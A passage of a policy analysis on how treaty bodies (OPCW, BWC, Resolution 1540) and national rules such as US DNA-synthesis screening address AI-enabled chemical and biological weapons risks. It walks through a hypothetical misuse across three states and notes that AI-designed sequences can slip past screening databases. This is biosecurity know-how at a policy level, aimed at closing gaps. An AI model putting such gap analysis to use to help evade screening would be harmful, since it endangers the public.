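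India applied this argument to AI in March 2026, when the OPCW's Executive Council discussed emerging technologies. The *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of India to the OPCW* (2026) called the "effective and non-discriminatory implementation" of the CWC's rules on peaceful use essential to the treaty. If rich countries withhold the best chemical software on security grounds, chemists in poorer countries may have to buy medicines or pesticides that they could have helped design.

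Donors worry that software they share could also help someone make a weapon, and that they cannot take it back. A country with weak export controls might also pass it on unintentionally. Britain therefore puts stronger export controls and lists of sensitive goods high among its priorities for Resolution 1540, according to the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*. Security Council members disagreed over export controls and the peaceful use of technology in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*.

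A country can support both weapons controls and peaceful uses of the same science. Thailand has called Resolution 1540 indispensable while describing peaceful biology and chemistry as "a key enabler of sustainable development", according to a United Nations transcript. Countries find it harder to agree on who decides when a sale is too dangerous, as in the BWC talks. Exporting governments may have secret reasons for refusing a sale, but a buyer who receives no explanation cannot tell a real security concern from an attempt to protect a company from competition.

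Better checks in the buyer's country could reduce this distrust, because a supplier who knows that they take place has less reason to refuse a sale. The OPCW is drafting voluntary guidelines to help companies find out who their customers are and what they want chemicals for. The guidelines are mainly for small firms and states with few resources, and the OPCW has discussed drafts at workshops in Colombo and Nairobi. They cover chemicals and would need changes before they suited AI tools.

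Smith and colleagues recommend treating digital skills as part of cooperation under Article X of the BWC. Donors would then help states run and maintain the software as well as obtain it. Donors would probably agree most readily to support tools that classify exports or draft reports, which would help very little with making a weapon. Software that designs proteins or plans chemical reactions would be much harder to agree on, although scientists in developing countries may need it more.

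## What do these efforts leave uncovered, and how could it be covered?

Training and legal help reach one country at a time, but a person who misuses AI can involve several countries. Suppose someone lives in state A, where it is not a crime to develop a biological weapon. This person downloads an open-weight AI model that a company in state B published, uses it to plan such a weapon, and orders synthetic DNA from a supplier in state C.

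### One project in three countries

| Step | Who has authority | Who has knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the model | Regulators in B, if B has a law on AI models | The company, and any institute that tested the model |
| The person asks the model for help | Police in A, if A has a law on weapons | Nobody else |
| The person orders DNA | Regulators and export officials in C | The supplier |
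| The parcel crosses the border | Customs in A | The supplier; customs only if it can identify the contents |
| The person works on a weapon | Police in A, if A has a law on weapons | Perhaps a colleague or neighbour |
| People fall ill | Health officials in A; UN investigators, if a state alleges an attack | Hospitals and laboratories |

The company in B probably knows best what its model can do, but not who is using it or why. If B were in the European Union, the law might have required the company to assess the risk before releasing the model. In A, the police have power over the person but no law to apply, and they cannot see what someone types into a program on a private computer.

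The order is the best chance to stop the project, because someone else, the supplier, now knows the DNA sequence and who the customer claims to be. If C requires suppliers to check orders, the supplier may refuse this one and report it. Otherwise, it may send the DNA in good faith.

Customs officers in A would have trouble recognising a small tube of DNA, and richer countries struggle with this too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. It adds that unlicensed laboratories in the United States have operated until someone found them by accident.

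International bodies play almost no part in the case until people fall ill. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and Resolution 1540 oblige state A to prevent such work, but no inspectors check whether it does. Another government could complain to the Security Council, but it is unlikely to know about the project.

Other bodies would be involved if the weapon or attacker were different. If the person had ordered toxic chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules for listed chemicals might have applied, and A could have asked the OPCW for help. If A's own army ran the project, A would be breaking the BWC, and its police would probably not investigate.

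### Why the gaps exist

The treaties put duties on states because their negotiators were mostly thinking of national weapons programmes, which needed money, buildings and staff. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI, cheaper DNA and automated laboratories are giving new actors abilities that only state programmes used to have. But the BWC puts no direct duties on the companies whose tools these actors use.

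Even a good national law has little effect on a model that people can download anywhere. Governments hesitate to forbid open publication because it has benefits, and restrictions can also hinder defenders. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts AI models, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 about a cyberattack on the company. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

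Many test results do not reach treaty officials, because of commercial interests and the fear of teaching attackers. Some of this secrecy is useful. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a plan by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls for policies on DNA orders that leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

Military and civilian AI also have separate forums. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is not allowed to deal with military matters, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Talks on autonomous weapons will continue in Geneva until 2028. The separation probably made the civilian forum easier to create, because armed forces did not need to fear it would examine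 their programmes. But neither forum is clearly responsible if an army uses a commercial model to design a biological weapon.

Some diplomats work on both biological and autonomous weapons. Frederico Meyer, who chairs the BWC talks, also spoke for Brazil at the November conference on autonomous weapons. Brazil and six other countries had unsuccessfully proposed negotiating rules there. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Meyer said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

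The need for consensus slows diplomacy further. By CBW Events' count, the BWC working group had spent 50 working days on the substance of its report before the August 2026 session. Five-year review cycles add to the delay, though they also keep costs down and leave time to prepare.

No international organisation leads on radiological weapons because no treaty covers them. The IAEA has the expertise and could take the lead if its members asked it to, though AI adds little to the risk from these weapons.

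### A new agreement on AI and biological weapons

In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to stop people using AI to make biological weapons (Semafor, *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*). On 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments at the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make these weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). He also asked for common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify them, and an international system for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

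The ban alone would change little, because the BWC already forbids developing a biological weapon by any method. Amodei's other requests would add more. A common test, for example, would give regulators in two countries the same evidence for deciding whether a model provides dangerous help. But the ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 never defined the thresholds for such help that they had planned to define.

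Governments at the Security Council were divided over international governance of AI. France's foreign minister called for an international framework, and China's ambassador wanted stronger regulation and more cross-border cooperation. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI central to his country's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "new global governance structure".

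Three weeks earlier, Lewis (2026) had argued in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that calls for such an agreement were "disconnected from reality". He writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington. In his view, governments negotiate seriously only when they share a fear, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that the danger needs a joint response. He thought that China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss AI seriously with Washington.

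Lewis thinks the United Nations is the wrong place to start because every additional participant makes agreement harder. He also thinks companies should not take part as equals. An agreement without China would have limited value, but China might join the talks to slow American progress. He recalls that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

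Lewis cites a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan as an example of how hard it is to check compliance from a distance. The United States bombed the plant in 1998 because of misleading evidence from satellite images and soil. Lewis describes the suspected weapons as biological, although American officials said at the time that the plant was involved in making a chemical weapon.

Part of this argument is now out of date, because China was willing to talk. Within a month of the article, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI. But the published wording of their agreement does not mention biological weapons, and the American position at the Security Council supports Lewis's doubts about the UN.

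Lewis also thinks AI changes the danger less than many people fear, because biological weapons are hard to deliver and can infect the attacker. He counts only two minor cases of use, which leaves out Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War and the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States. The risk of infection may deter a government, but it is less likely to deter someone who is willing to die.

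The United States and China would have to agree first, and they could begin with a short joint statement like the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons. That would take little more than diplomats' time. Common tests would require computing power, access to companies' models, and scientists with security clearance. Neither step would catch someone using a model that is already public, and an agreement about chatbots might not cover specialised tools that design genomes.

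A narrow agreement could also draw attention away from other dangers. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures under the treaty must cover the full range of threats, including attacks on agriculture and equipment as well as risks from AI.

States could address AI risks in chemistry through the OPCW. *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) asked OPCW members to develop international norms on how the chemical industry may use AI. Even if members adopted such norms, companies would have to follow them only where national law required it.

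### A channel between AI institutes and treaty bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart may learn that an AI model has a dangerous new ability months before treaty officials do. A regular channel could let them warn those officials without sharing sensitive details. Suppose the British institute finds that a model reliably corrects the mistakes beginners make when working with a class of toxic chemicals. It could tell the OPCW what kind of task the model helps with, how skilled the user needs to be, and whether anyone can download the model, while leaving out the test questions and answers.

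The OPCW could then warn national authorities or ask its advisers to study that class of chemicals. For biology, there is no obvious recipient until states agree on the BWC's science body.

The institute's own government would have to approve each notice, and often the company would too, since companies submit most models to the institutes voluntarily. The treaty body's members would need to accept rules on who may read the notices. A few officials and a secure computer system at each end might be enough, so the channel would be cheap compared with a new organisation.

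Secrecy is the main difficulty, because staff at these organisations come from many countries, including rivals of the state that did the test. A detailed notice might help an attacker if it leaked, but the OPCW might be unable to act on a vague one. The OPCW could more easily help the institutes, since its chemists could improve the institutes' tests without receiving the full results.

The channel would not cover models that no institute has tested, including many specialised biology tools. China, which is outside the institutes' network, would need a separate arrangement. Even a perfect warning would not stop the person in state A, though it might lead the supplier's government to check certain orders more closely.

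The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* makes a related proposal to routinely include specialists in biology and emerging risks in diplomatic work. It says existing bodies find it hard to work together because they have developed with different goals and participants. A government could try this without anyone else's consent by adding a tester from its AI institute to its BWC delegation. The tester could explain what the evidence means but would still have to keep the most sensitive results secret.

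### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it from a digital sequence. In 2002 scientists showed that they could build a virus this way. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American controls since then as a series of reactions by government and industry.

Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* how a DNA supplier like his own company screens orders. The supplier compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many companies follow a common procedure written by an industry group, but nobody punishes those that do not, and a competitor that skips the checks can deliver faster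 and win the order.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties:

- Researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
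- Suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must normally refuse any job that verified software has not authorised.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's institution.

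NIST will test the software and the suppliers, which until now have mostly vouched for themselves. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. But Endy doubted NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time, and the policy makes the agency's duties depend on available funding.

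The policy does not cover companies, laboratories or individuals that receive no federal money. If state C were the United States, the person in state A would probably be an ordinary private customer. A supplier that also serves federally funded researchers might screen everyone's orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that nothing requires it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for the checks.

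Congress could close this gap for American suppliers. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill under which the Commerce Department would require companies that make genes to screen their orders and customers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026)). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and pass the result early in 2027. The rules would then apply to both foreign and American customers, whoever pays for their research, and the Commerce Department would review them every two years. The new White House policy calls for a review only every four years, and a later president can change it without Congress.

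The idea has unusually wide support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed in June by biologists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials, called for compulsory screening and record-keeping. Gammack says responsible suppliers want binding rules because such rules would stop competitors from undercutting them. He also favours a federal law over separate state laws, such as one under discussion in California, because customers can order elsewhere.

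The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University calls the cost of screening modest for suppliers, while Gammack says that screening is costly to run and delays some orders. The work also falls on universities. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the new policy to greatly increase the load on institutions' biosafety officers.

No binding international standard requires countries to screen DNA orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. She recommends matching these rules to the voluntary standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which would make it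 easier for other countries to adopt the same checks.

This route needs only Congress to act and foreign companies to want American customers, so it could be quicker than negotiating with dozens of governments. It would not reach suppliers that don't sell to the United States. In 2025 the Center for Health Security wrote that many suppliers outside the United States did not screen. Monrad and colleagues hope that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers worldwide will check both orders and customers, and that 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry met the first target, almost one supplier in five might still skip at least one check.

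The strongest objection to screening is that it covers only one route to a biological weapon. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it, and that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

Screening can also miss sequences designed by AI, because they may not resemble anything in the databases. Gammack therefore wants better screening technology as well as compulsory participation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants NIST to test the software on AI-designed sequences. Even with these changes, DNA screening would not address chemical or radiological weapons.

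### The 1925 Geneva Protocol as a fallback

If the BWC talks fail, governments could turn to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and has more than 140 member states. The Protocol has no secretariat, budget or regular conferences, so it has no rule that members must decide by consensus.

France is the Protocol's depositary, so it keeps the official records of who has joined. In January 1989, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, France hosted a conference in Paris for the Protocol's members and other interested states. The 149 countries attending condemned chemical weapons and urged negotiators to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they did in 1992. France could call a similar meeting on biological weapons and AI. It has already convened the Security Council's September meeting on AI, and a French ambassador is a vice-chair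 of the BWC working group.

Such a meeting could set up a group of scientific advisers for the states that want one. Those states would have to agree on its tasks and pay for it, but a single opponent could not stop them unless they chose to work by consensus, as the Paris conference did. If Russia, Iran or the United States stayed away, the group would have less access to their experts and less influence on their governments.

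The UN General Assembly offers another way to use the Protocol. In 1987 it asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of attacks that might violate the ban, and that request is the basis of today's investigation mechanism. The Assembly decides by vote, so a majority could ask for a review of whether investigators are ready for a germ that AI helped design. Member states or donors would have to fund the extra training and laboratory work.

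The main objection to this plan is that the Protocol is much weaker than the BWC. It bans use in war but not development or possession, and some members have kept reservations that let them retaliate in kind. The Protocol would not cover the person in state A at any stage. Governments that dislike the BWC talks could also use a new forum as an excuse to abandon them. The Protocol is therefore more useful for advice and investigations than as a replacement for the BWC.

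### A joint group of secretariats

The staff of the OPCW, the BWC support unit and the IAEA could also form a joint group on AI with UNODA and the Resolution 1540 experts. When a company releases a model that is good at both chemistry and biology, the group could write one assessment for all its members. The group could also agree in advance who deals with toxins, and name an official to follow radiological questions. Small delegations would get one briefing instead of several.

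The heads of the secretariats could probably start informal meetings themselves. They could build on the joint training by the OPCW and the BWC unit, and on the UN working group that INTERPOL chairs. A permanent group with its own budget would need approval from several governing bodies, and some states would ask whether officials were taking on tasks that members had not given them.

Even a small group would be hard to staff and fund. The BWC unit has four posts, so assigning one person full time would take a quarter of its staff, and the OPCW has little money to spare. Confidentiality would also limit the group's work, because states gave the OPCW and the IAEA sensitive information for specific purposes, and the two organisations cannot simply share it with each other. The group would have no access to companies' private test results, and no secretariat could speak for those in charge of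 nuclear command.

### Whether overlap is a fault

Overlapping bodies can make up for one another's failures, which is an advantage over the tidier solution of giving one organisation responsibility for AI and all these weapons. The members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on nothing in 2026, but the General Assembly had already adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by majority vote. The OPCW finished its report on AI while BWC members were still arguing over who should write one. If a single body had been responsible for all of this work and operated by consensus, one objection could have stopped it.

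Overlap also helps against individual attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI company, the DNA supplier and customs each have a 50% chance of stopping the person in state A. If each check works independently of the others, the person gets past all three 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A single check would have to work 87.5% of the time to do as well.

In practice the checks are not independent. If state A has no law against these weapons, its customs officers and its police may both fail to act. If the person uses an open-weight model, the company cannot intervene, which leaves only the supplier and customs. If each of these has a 50% chance of stopping the person, the person succeeds a quarter of the time, and if customs cannot identify the parcel, that rises to half. So overlap protects people only if several bodies can act, and two forums that discuss the same danger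 without any power over it add no protection.

More forums also mean more work for small delegations, and they let a government choose whichever one suits it. In 2025, for example, Russia wanted the nuclear-weapon states to discuss AI among themselves first. The General Assembly could vote anyway because it did not need those states' permission, and any new group or channel should preserve its freedom to do so.
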